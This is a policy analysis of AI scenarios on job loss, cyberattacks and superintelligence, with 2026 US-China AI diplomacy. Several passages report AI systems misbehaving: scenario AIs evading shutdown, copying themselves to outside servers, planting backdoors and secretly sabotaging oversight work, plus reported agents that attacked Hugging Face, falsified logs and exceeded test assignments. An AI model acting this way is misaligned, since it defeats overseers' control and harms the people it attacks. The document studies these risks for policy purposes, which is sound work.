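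Wage insurance replaces part of the pay a displaced worker loses by taking a lower-paid job. It would suit the Open Frontier scenario, where most displaced workers find new jobs but often at much lower wages. It wouldn't help the half who find no work in the Transformation Economy scenario, who would need income support. Barhoumi and colleagues argue that benefits should depend less on having had a job, and in more extreme cases they expect pressure for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues still saw a risk of catastrophic inequality and unemployment, so they evidently didn't expect ordinary measures to be enough in every case.

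These policies also need funding. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is almost the same as it would be without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. Taxes on wages might therefore raise about as much as before, but the cost of supporting the unemployed would be much larger. Barhoumi and colleagues suggest taxing capital income and unusually high profits more effectively, and advise against a blunt "robot tax" because it could discourage useful investment.

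### When job loss calls for coordination

A domestic profit tax raises less if the profits go abroad. Suppose a British firm spends £10 million a year on staff, and the state collects 30% of that, or £3 million. The firm replaces them with an AI service that costs £2 million, so its profit rises by £8 million, and a 25% profit tax brings in £2 million. The state has lost £1 million a year. Now suppose the only sellers are two American companies, which charge £8 million. The British firm's profit rises by only £2 million and the tax on it is £500,000, so the state has lost £2.5 million a year and also has former employees to support.

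These figures are invented, but the British government is in roughly this position in Transformation Economy, where two American companies dominate the market. Barhoumi and colleagues expect the problem to be worst in countries that buy AI services but don't produce them. Britain could tax purchases of AI services, although British firms would probably bear part of the cost. Alternatively, countries could agree on where AI companies should pay tax on their profits, but the United States, whose agreement would matter most, has the least to gain from sharing the revenue.

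Countries that do have AI companies face tax competition. If one raises taxes on capital, investors can move their money to another, so each country has a reason to undercut the others and all end up with less revenue. Agreeing on a common minimum rate would help. Taxing the owners as individuals, which Barhoumi and colleagues also recommend, may reduce the need for such an agreement, since people are usually harder to move than company profits.

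A government might also want firms to adopt AI more slowly so that workers have time to adjust. In The Age of Displacement, some governments try this, but competition makes the limits "economically and politically untenable". That would mean limits last only if countries adopt them together. The World Economic Forum gives little argument that competition would have this effect, though, and the effect is unlikely to be equally strong in every sector. Foreign rivals can take customers from a carmaker that automates slowly, but they can't take pupils from a primary school, so countries could probably protect many jobs in schools, hospitals and local services on their own, if they were willing to pay more for those services.

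Even Augmented Growth, which has the top score for cooperation, has no international agreement about jobs. Its shared standards cover safety and military AI, and people stay employed mostly because of domestic conditions. Barhoumi and colleagues call for international cooperation on taxation and technical standards, but on jobs they would rather help workers move than hold back the technology. To justify a joint slowdown in adoption, a scenario would have to show that this help had failed and that countries that slowed down alone had lost more than they saved.

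## Scenarios about cyberattacks and the cooperation they support

Scenarios about cyberattacks lead to international coordination more readily than scenarios about job loss, because a government can pay for retraining and benefits on its own but can't arrest a hacker who lives abroad or inspect the AI model the hacker uses. Cyberattack scenarios support different kinds of coordination, mainly because the assumed attacker differs.

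### What the writer has to specify

A cyber scenario depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, who has access to capable models, who the attackers are (states, criminals or AI systems acting on their own), and whether anyone intended the harm.

The balance between attack and defence is hard to determine because an AI that finds flaws in software helps criminals break in but also helps the software's owner fix the flaws first. In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on large companies and 1,000 on small ones, and 2% succeed, causing 20 break-ins in each group. AI then lets the attackers make ten times as many attempts on each group. The large companies use AI to fix their flaws, which cuts the success rate to 0.2%, so they still have 20 break-ins. The small companies change nothing and have 200. Defence could easily keep pace in one part of an economy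 while failing in another.

GO-Science reduces all this to one security score, which covers both how well people can control AI and how much malicious people gain from it. A world where people control AI well but malicious people gain a lot from it would be hard to place on that scale.

### The same AI with different defences

In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI outperforms human experts at cybersecurity, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier scores 2.

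In Slow Burn, AI-enabled cyberattacks are common, and states launch many of them. But defenders use AI to find and fix software flaws, and new software has far fewer flaws. These defences keep the attacks from seriously raising tensions between states. AI agents sometimes surprise their operators by deleting emails or documents, but the consequences are limited.

In Open Frontier, open models are almost as good as the best closed ones. Users can easily retrain them to remove the safeguards, and their use is hard to monitor. AI can run hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and hostile groups often disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems. Some of these systems have coordinated vast numbers of copies, gathered resources and evaded attempts to shut them down.

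Open models don't obviously favour attackers, since defenders can download them too and GO-Science accepts that more people can check them for faults. Other differences between the two futures could also explain part of the gap in security. Firms in Open Frontier give AI agents more access and autonomy, so an attacker who hijacks an agent can do more damage. That future also includes a conflict in East Asia and escalating state cyberwarfare. A minister therefore can't assume that banning open models would improve security by the full two points.

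A Western ban might not achieve much in the Open Frontier scenario, because China is the main supplier of AI outside the US and Europe, and Western rules have little influence over its leading systems.

### A model that nobody can recall

The Centre for Future Generations tells its cyber stories in much more detail. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, set out the full storylines, including Decentralised Mayhem, one of the two endings of the Plateau scenario. In late 2027, an American company called OmniAI releases an open model that is good at finding software flaws. OmniAI adds safeguards meant to survive retraining and holds back the software that turns the model into a reliable agent. Campaigners call for regulation, but governments see open models as a cheap way to improve public services. Events then go as follows:

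1. In December 2027, a research collective removes the safeguards without making the model any less capable, and unrestricted copies spread online. OmniAI urges everyone to improve their security, but few do.
2. Hackers automate their attacks. The attacks are often unsophisticated, but there are enough of them to overwhelm small companies, shops and local governments.
3. Major powers often look the other way when the victims are in rival countries. After hackers compromise thousands of American servers, the US shuts down the infected systems, which causes billions of dollars in damage.
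4. NATO turns a cyber defence centre into a round-the-clock hub, and the EU gives its cybersecurity agency police powers. The US, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.
5. Small companies end up paying the makers of closed models to protect them.

The ban comes too late for OmniAI's model, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. It's also hard to see why China would pass much the same ban as the US and the EU when relations between the major powers are deteriorating and mostly Western countries attend the next AI summit. The measures by NATO and the EU are easier to believe, since they only require existing allies to cooperate more.

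### A theft of $140,000

The crisis in the centre's Diplomacy scenario begins with a much smaller loss. In September 2027, a company called FrontierAI releases Nova, a personal AI agent. Months earlier, Nova had installed backdoors in the company's systems while helping its engineers improve security. When a user tells Nova to make quick money from cryptocurrency, it uses one of the backdoors to copy itself to rented servers in several countries, and the copies start running scams and committing small thefts.

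FrontierAI is slow to respond, and researchers at a nonprofit recognise Nova's style in the scam messages. The copies take about $140,000 before the company, cloud providers and US Cyber Command shut them down.

Within weeks, AI safety is at the top of the diplomatic agenda. The US president asks companies to pause new releases, and the American and Chinese leaders set up a hotline. At a summit in Washington in early 2028, governments agree to pool money for safety research and announce a global institute in London. They also discuss an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the plans stay vague.

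A year later, another company warns that terrorists could use its newest model to make a bioweapon. The two presidents use the hotline to negotiate a deal that lets their companies keep developing more capable models but bars them from releasing those models to the public. Both countries also ban open models trained with more than 10^27 operations.

The deal, designed to stop terrorists, makes misuse harder but doesn't cover military AI or what companies build for their own use. In one of the scenario's endings, it also prevents safety researchers outside the US from studying the newest models, which makes it harder to find out whether the AI itself is safe.

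The damage in Decentralised Mayhem is more than 10,000 times as large as the theft in Diplomacy, but cooperation goes further in Diplomacy. In the story, this is partly because no rival state was behind the theft and Chinese researchers had already helped start a working group on verifying AI treaties. But the team also assumed an agreement from the start, so it needed an incident that would lead to one.

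### Three attackers, three programmes

A policy writer can start from the same fear of AI-enabled hacking and arrive at very different recommendations.

| Assumed attacker | Policies this supports | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile state | Export controls on AI chips, closed models | Allies, against the rival |
| Criminals | Shared defences, police work across borders | All states with victims or suspects |
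| AI agents acting beyond their instructions | Incident reporting, a channel between governments | Rivals, since the agents could come from either |

The US and China were doing all three to some extent in November 2026. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, and that Bessent's department helped write it. Bessent also leads the talks with China on warning each other about AI threats. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that President Xi Jinping said joint work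 against online fraud had produced good results.

A government can pursue all three programmes at once, but they hinder one another. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation called the danger academic and changed the subject to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap.

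Victims may also be unable to tell which kind of attacker they face. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A hotline would help, but a state that had attacked deliberately could use it to blame a faulty agent. A warning would be much more convincing if it came with evidence the other side could check.

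### What happened in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute has used simulations to test how far AI agents go beyond their instructions. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, so the results don't describe the product that customers use.

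A government also can't tell from these results alone whether it is heading for Slow Burn or Open Frontier, because they measure only attack. It would need to know how quickly organisations fix their security flaws and how often attacks on the weakest organisations succeed.

The evidence about accidents is more direct. Nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the exercise was scored.

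GO-Science published its scenarios only a month before that attack. The attack resembled the coordinated runaway systems in Open Frontier more than the deleted emails in Slow Burn. But the agents came from a company that keeps its best models closed, so a ban on open models, which Open Frontier seems to support, would not have prevented the attack.

As in the story of Nova, the company whose AI was responsible for the attack was also not the first to raise the alarm. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had already made the attack public. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, the US government could not have given Beijing a reliable explanation before 20 July, even with a working hotline.

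### The US–China incident channel

The two governments began discussing an emergency channel for AI before any of these incidents. After the failed talks in Switzerland, they agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. At first, the Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the discussions. But by May 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported, officials were discussing a channel again because Mythos, a new Anthropic model, had alarmed both governments. Many people in government and industry regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon.

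Before the leaders' summit in September, Bessent said that the United States and China had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). The summit produced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence".

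According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, Bessent added in November that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents, and that he expected them to share methods for testing models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

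The definition of an incident matters just as much. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Nova's break-in at an American company would meet Triolo's test, but a theft of $140,000 would be unlikely to meet Chan's. If governments used the channel only for serious harm, they might not report the kind of incident that leads to cooperation in Diplomacy.

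Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues for settling such questions in advance, as the nuclear industry does. The IAEA has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so nobody has to negotiate definitions during a crisis. Mengesha also proposes a registry for AI. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file their plans for every scenario. The authority could then see where the plans conflicted or everyone was relying on someone else to act.

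Governments also can't report incidents they don't know about, and Triolo thinks both countries would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report incidents. Few countries seem to have such rules. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which researchers at Chinese institutions wrote with international contributors, examined public information on 24 countries. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

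Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed never to let AI take major military action on its own, but no written statement from the talks includes this. Public reports do not make clear whether officials held the AI dialogue round due that month. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that the two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

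### Do visible incidents produce cooperation?

Mengesha reports that many researchers expect governments to accept costly AI safety measures only after a harmful incident or a near miss. GO-Science's scenarios give this idea mixed support. In Augmented Growth, earlier incidents lead allies to agree on safety standards. Open Frontier also has serious incidents, including some between states, but the world has split into American and Chinese spheres of influence and cooperation scores only 2.

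The best precedent for an AI incident channel is probably the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which requires states to warn others about releases of radiation that could cross borders. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments on both sides of the Cold War had adopted the convention. But cyberattacks are much easier to hide than radiation, which other countries could measure for themselves. Governments also already had the IAEA as a place to negotiate, and AI has no equivalent.

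The WannaCry attack of May 2017 had a different result. It spread to about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The following month, a United Nations group of experts that included Americans, Russians and Chinese failed to agree on how international law applies to cyberattacks. The dispute was older than WannaCry, and a month was little time to resolve it, but a visible and costly attack was clearly not enough to bring agreement. The US and Britain later blamed North Korea, and countries find it harder to cooperate after an attack by a state than after an accident.

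An incident can also leave governments unsure how close they are to a catastrophe, which is the most important uncertainty. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change in which a group suffers a catastrophe unless its members contribute enough to prevent it. When players don't know where the threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even among those who want it. Governments learned from the break-in at Hugging Face that AI agents can act together against a real company without orders, but not how close such agents are to causing a catastrophe.

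The events of 2026 only partly support the claim. Officials revived the talks in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, because of what Mythos could do. The attack may still have helped them reach a deal by September. Governments have also done far less than those in Diplomacy did after losing $140,000, and the alarm has not led to anything close to a treaty. Trump still opposes what he calls "globalist regulation", and Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

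## Scenarios about very capable AI, from keeping a lead to agreeing a slowdown

An incident channel helps governments deal with the AI agents they already have, but many policy writers worry more about AI that outperforms human experts at most cognitive work, which they think could arrive within a few years. Writers who share this expectation still recommend opposite policies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States should get much further ahead of China before such AI arrives, mainly for fear that an authoritarian government will have the best AI. AI Futures Project mainly fears the AI itself and argues that the two countries should agree to delay it by ten years.

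### Anthropic's two futures for 2028

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic expects AI that transforms the economy and the military balance to arrive by 2028, and describes two ways the competition with China could stand by then.

| In 2028 | Commanding lead | Close race |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | American models are 12–24 months ahead, and the gap is growing | Chinese models are a few months behind |
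| Chips | China struggles to smuggle American chips or use them abroad | Chinese companies still buy, smuggle or rent them |
| World market | Chinese AI competes only in a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Cybersecurity | Democracies use AI to secure their systems | Chinese military hackers get into more critical infrastructure |

The US reaches the commanding lead by closing the gaps in its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, acting against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and promoting American AI abroad.

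The argument depends on computing power, because more of it produces better models and lets researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms. As AI does more of the research, the country with the most chips should pull further ahead. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another estimate in the paper is that, with tighter controls, the US would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have stayed close only by distilling American models, smuggling chips and renting them in other countries. The American rule of November 2026 has since restricted the renting.

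The best argument for keeping a lead is that it gives whoever holds it time for safety testing. A developer that is 18 months ahead can spend a year testing a dangerous model and still release it first, but a developer that is four months ahead can't. Anthropic expects a close race to push American and Chinese companies to skip precautions and to make governments reluctant to regulate. It also has evidence that Chinese developers currently take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of last year, and one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The US could adopt most of the measures for keeping a lead without China's consent, which makes them much easier to adopt than a treaty.

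Anthropic also supports talks with China on AI safety, and claims these talks are most likely to succeed when the US is far ahead. The history of nuclear weapons offers little support for this claim. In 1946, when the US was the only country with the bomb, it proposed international control and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first agreed to limit missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were much closer to parity. A country that is far behind may see any limit as a way to keep it behind.

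### The futures Anthropic left out

In the close-race scenario, the gap between American and Chinese models is roughly what it is today. Anthropic warns in its introduction that China could even overtake the US, but in the scenario Chinese models are still slightly behind. The paper therefore mostly compares widening the present lead with keeping it. That is still a reasonable concern, because being six months behind matters more when the models can do more.

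Anthropic also pairs each policy with the result it expects. In one future the US tightens its controls and gets a long lead, and in the other it does neither. Anthropic doesn't include a future in which the US tightens its controls and China keeps up anyway, for example by finding better algorithms or making more of its own chips. It gives reasons to doubt that this would happen, but doesn't test its policy against the possibility.

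The most important omission is a future in which the US has a commanding lead and then loses control of its own AI. Neither scenario includes an AI with goals its developers didn't intend, although Anthropic has studied that danger for years. Neither includes an agreement between the two governments to limit AI development. A reader choosing between only these two futures will pick the commanding lead.

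Anthropic would gain commercially from all three measures. Its Chinese competitors would have fewer chips, the law would protect its models from copying, and the government would help to sell American AI abroad. This is a reason to look for futures the scenarios leave out, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Other writers dispute the evidence on export controls. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby returned from a visit to China arguing that the controls had failed, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026), published four days before Anthropic's paper. The Hindustan Times column *The Jensen Huang Panic* rejects the word "loophole" for China's use of American chips in other countries. It describes this as a deliberate trade-off that drew Chinese business away from China's own chipmakers and gave the US a chance to see what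 Chinese companies were doing.

### "Take-Off": the danger without a remedy

GO-Science describes a future in which the world's best AI is American and out of control. In its Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 and compresses decades of scientific breakthroughs into years. During training, the leading system picked up a goal of resisting human control, which its developers didn't notice. It secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and the fixes appear to work.

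In Take-Off, the US also restricts chip exports and worries about the theft of its technology, but its lead doesn't protect it from its own AI. Anthropic could reply that officials in the scenario dismiss the warnings because China is close behind. The scenario can't settle this, because GO-Science didn't write a version with a two-year US lead.

In the most extreme case, the AI threatens humanity's existence by 2040. GO-Science doesn't recommend a treaty, a pause or anything else to prevent this, since its scenarios are "not a statement of policy". Its guidance includes universal support for safety standards only as an example of a shock, under things "we don't expect to happen". A department that wanted to explore an agreed slowdown would have to write most of that scenario itself.

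### AI 2040: a slowdown on purpose

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments step in and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without government action, companies in the scenario would have built it in 2030. AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", though it thinks the plan is plausible enough to aim for.

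AI keeps improving during those ten years. The governments allow more data centres, which they regulate, but hold back improvements in algorithms, so most progress comes from extra computing power. Research ideas have to be fully public because they are easier to hide than large data centres, whose chips can be counted. Publishing them at least means that neither government has to guess which ideas the other is keeping secret.

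The treaty is meant to give alignment research time to overtake research on making AI more powerful. According to one commenter on the announcement, the writers expect the treaty to fall apart eventually, so the delay is only as useful as the safety work done before then.

Many of the objections in that discussion come from people who want to go further. One commenter expects researchers to discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Regulating giant data centres would then achieve little, the commenter argues, and publishing ideas would be the worst possible policy. The commenter would restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and have the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. One of the scenario's writers replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks,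 but was open to them if governments had the will and could reduce the harm.

Another commenter pointed out that the stricter scheme could also fail if both governments learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, because each could then run superintelligent AI in secret. The agreement would then hold only if both feared the AI enough not to use it even when nobody was watching, which is much more demanding than being willing to sign.

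A third proposal would reverse Plan A's priorities by letting algorithms improve and restricting the supply of chips. The commenter who made it thinks that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years on its own. Suppose an AI's capability depends on its hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and the world has agreed to cap the product at 1,000. Under something like Plan A, that could mean 1,000 units of hardware with an efficiency of 1. A cheat who hides 1% of the hardware and discovers a hundredfold improvement has 10 × 100 = 1,000, as much as everyone else combined. If the world instead has 10 units of hardware with an efficiency of 100, a cheat who hides 1% of it has only 0.1 × 100 = 10.

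These figures are invented, but they show a real weakness in holding back algorithms while building data centres. Restricting chips has a different weakness, which is that better algorithms make the chips people already own more dangerous, and those would be hard to collect under any treaty. More data centres also bring more of AI's benefits, which may make Plan A easier for voters and companies to accept.

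Some readers would prefer to wait much longer. The scenario includes an alternative called Plan S, a halt of more than 25 years, and one of the scenario's writers conceded that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". A supporter of a long halt suggested using the time to increase human intelligence, because people may be nowhere near understanding alignment. The writer replied that smarter people might build superintelligence faster, and that the world could also prepare in other ways, such as with reliable lie detectors or a rule requiring developers to prove their systems safe.

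### AI as a normal technology

All of these writers assume that very capable AI would quickly become very powerful. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that people will remain in control of AI and that its effects will take decades. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

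Narayanan and Kapoor separate four steps that forecasters often treat as one. Researchers improve AI methods, companies build products from them, people start using the products, and organisations then reorganise their work to take full advantage of them. The last two steps depend on habits, laws and investment, and they are slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital, for example, won't let an AI prescribe drugs unsupervised as soon as it passes a medical exam. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that greater intelligence automatically brings greater power, because people decide what a system can access and can use other AI to watch it.

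They therefore recommend resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm whatever its source. Against hackers, for example, this means fixing software and limiting what each program can do. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few approved developers. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, so enforcement would have to be very intrusive, and relying on a few developers would leave the world more vulnerable if one of them failed. An agreement to pause would have many of the same drawbacks, and in their view it would delay a useful technology to prevent a speculative disaster.

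AI's small effect on overall employment so far fits this view well. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with it, because the attack happened before any customer had adopted the system, so the caution of hospitals and banks offered no protection. However, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Better isolation of the agents, the kind of ordinary precaution Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, might have prevented the attack.

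Resilience would be worth having even if its advocates are wrong about everything else. It would not be enough in a future like Take-Off, where AI already runs the critical systems people would need to recover. Someone who gives that future a 1% chance may accept the risk, but someone who gives it a 20% chance will want more protection than better software provides.

### The autumn calls to slow down

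Anthropic's position changed within months of its May paper. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that governments should do more because transparency from companies was no longer enough. An open letter on pacing AI appeared at the end of July, according to a discussion in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down.

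In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for pacing frontier AI. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face attack made him worry that in 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

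He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
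2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The May paper had not proposed that American companies slow down. But Amodei kept its policy on China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still wanted chip controls and measures against distillation, and that he did not want any slowdown to let China overtake the US. In effect, he now wants to use part of the US lead to work on safety while preventing China from catching up in that time.

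Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and said his company would also admit independent evaluators, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Holding them back would make public products safer but would not slow the research inside the companies that worries Amodei.

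The policy writer Aditya Sinha notes in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* that none of the executives named a rate of progress, so they gave up nothing by agreeing. He says that in August, Musk and the heads of Meta and Nvidia called President Trump to stop a proposed industry regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories, which is the usual worry when companies ask for regulation. Sinha concedes that this worry doesn't fit Anthropic perfectly, because the Pentagon had blacklisted the company in March, and companies don't normally control a government that is punishing them.

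Anthropic went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and pacing. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

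Suppose a new model normally takes 120 days to build with the help of the previous one, and any wait before researchers can use the previous one adds fully to that time. A 14-day wait would slow progress by about 10%, and a 90-day wait by 43%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using an older model while they waited.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it bound every country and company. This is a good question because Amodei gives several reasons for his view. A verified agreement would remove his objection if it is that authoritarian states would get ahead, but not if he thinks the benefits of AI are too great to delay or that Anthropic can build it safely.

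### How likely is loss of control?

The chance of losing control matters so much because it changes what each government would want to do even if it trusted the other. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1 to a state, losing it costs 1, and losing control of AI costs everyone 9. If the rival has stopped, continuing alone is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p,

where p is the chance of losing control. A government that believes p is below 10% will continue whatever its rival promises. One that believes it is 20% would rather stop, provided the rival really has.

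If the rival hasn't stopped, the same government may still race. Suppose the risk is 20% when only the rival continues and 25% when both do, with each equally likely to win. Stopping is worth −0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −2.6, and racing is worth −0.25 × 9 = −2.25. Both governments would prefer a joint halt, but both race because neither can be sure the other will stop. An agreement with good verification would help most in this case, and much less if the governments thought the danger was small.

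The figures are invented, but Sinha describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models the race similarly. The preprint's 15% chance of catastrophe is the median answer in a survey, so it is an opinion rather than a measurement.

Evidence on this is hard to collect, since the AI in Take-Off looks safe until it is too late. More incidents like the one at Hugging Face would raise the estimate, but a year without any wouldn't lower it much. A better test would be to have one team train a model with a hidden goal and another team try to find that goal. If the second team regularly failed with today's models, nobody should be confident about stronger ones.

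### Can the US hold its lead?

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that the US was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". His argument assumes that China would continue at the same speed if the US slowed down.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges the assumption that an American slowdown would let China catch up. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, measured by public release. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. By one estimate, distillation wins back about half of this for China. Chinese companies can also buy older training data cheaply and copy methods that American companies have already proved. If American companies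 held back their new models for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change.

The same figures show how much a slowdown could shorten the lead. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling of the advantage in computing power adds about 13 / 4 = 3.25 months. If American companies gave up half of their computing power, they would lose roughly three months of the lead rather than half of it. ChinaTalk concludes that the US could regulate its companies without waiting for an agreement with China.

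But this arithmetic also casts doubt on the upper end of Anthropic's forecast. By the same rule, an 11-fold advantage in computing power is worth about 11 months, and a 24-month lead would need an advantage of more than 160-fold. Anthropic would say that AI-assisted research will make computing power count for more than it has so far, which could be true, but past data can't confirm it.

The next year should show how much Chinese AI progress depends on American help. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Customers can still see what American coding agents do, such as editing files and running tests, so rivals can keep learning from them. If the defences and the new chip rule hold and Chinese progress depends as heavily on American models as ChinaTalk thinks, the gap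 should start to grow. If it stays at seven months, China needs American help less than either Anthropic or ChinaTalk believes.

### Can anyone verify an agreement, and would both sides accept one?

Sinha criticises Amodei's idea of modelling a speed limit for AI on the Cold War agreements that limited missiles, citing the 1963 test ban. The nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they couldn't reliably detect them. Satellites can count missile silos, but from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks just like one where it is answering users' questions.

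This is a strong objection to a limit on the rate of self-improvement, but a much weaker one to a limit on the number or use of chips, which inspectors could check on site. Plan A needs both kinds of check because it holds back algorithms as well as regulating data centres. The embedded evaluators are a useful trial, because if they can't tell whether a cooperative American company is obeying a limit on the rate of self-improvement, inspectors have little chance of doing so in a secretive Chinese one. TheZvi says the companies have so far given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect their trade secrets, and governments would have more to hide.

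Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in a slowdown. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto quotes the Global Times calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had asked for a slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay, which made that reading easy.

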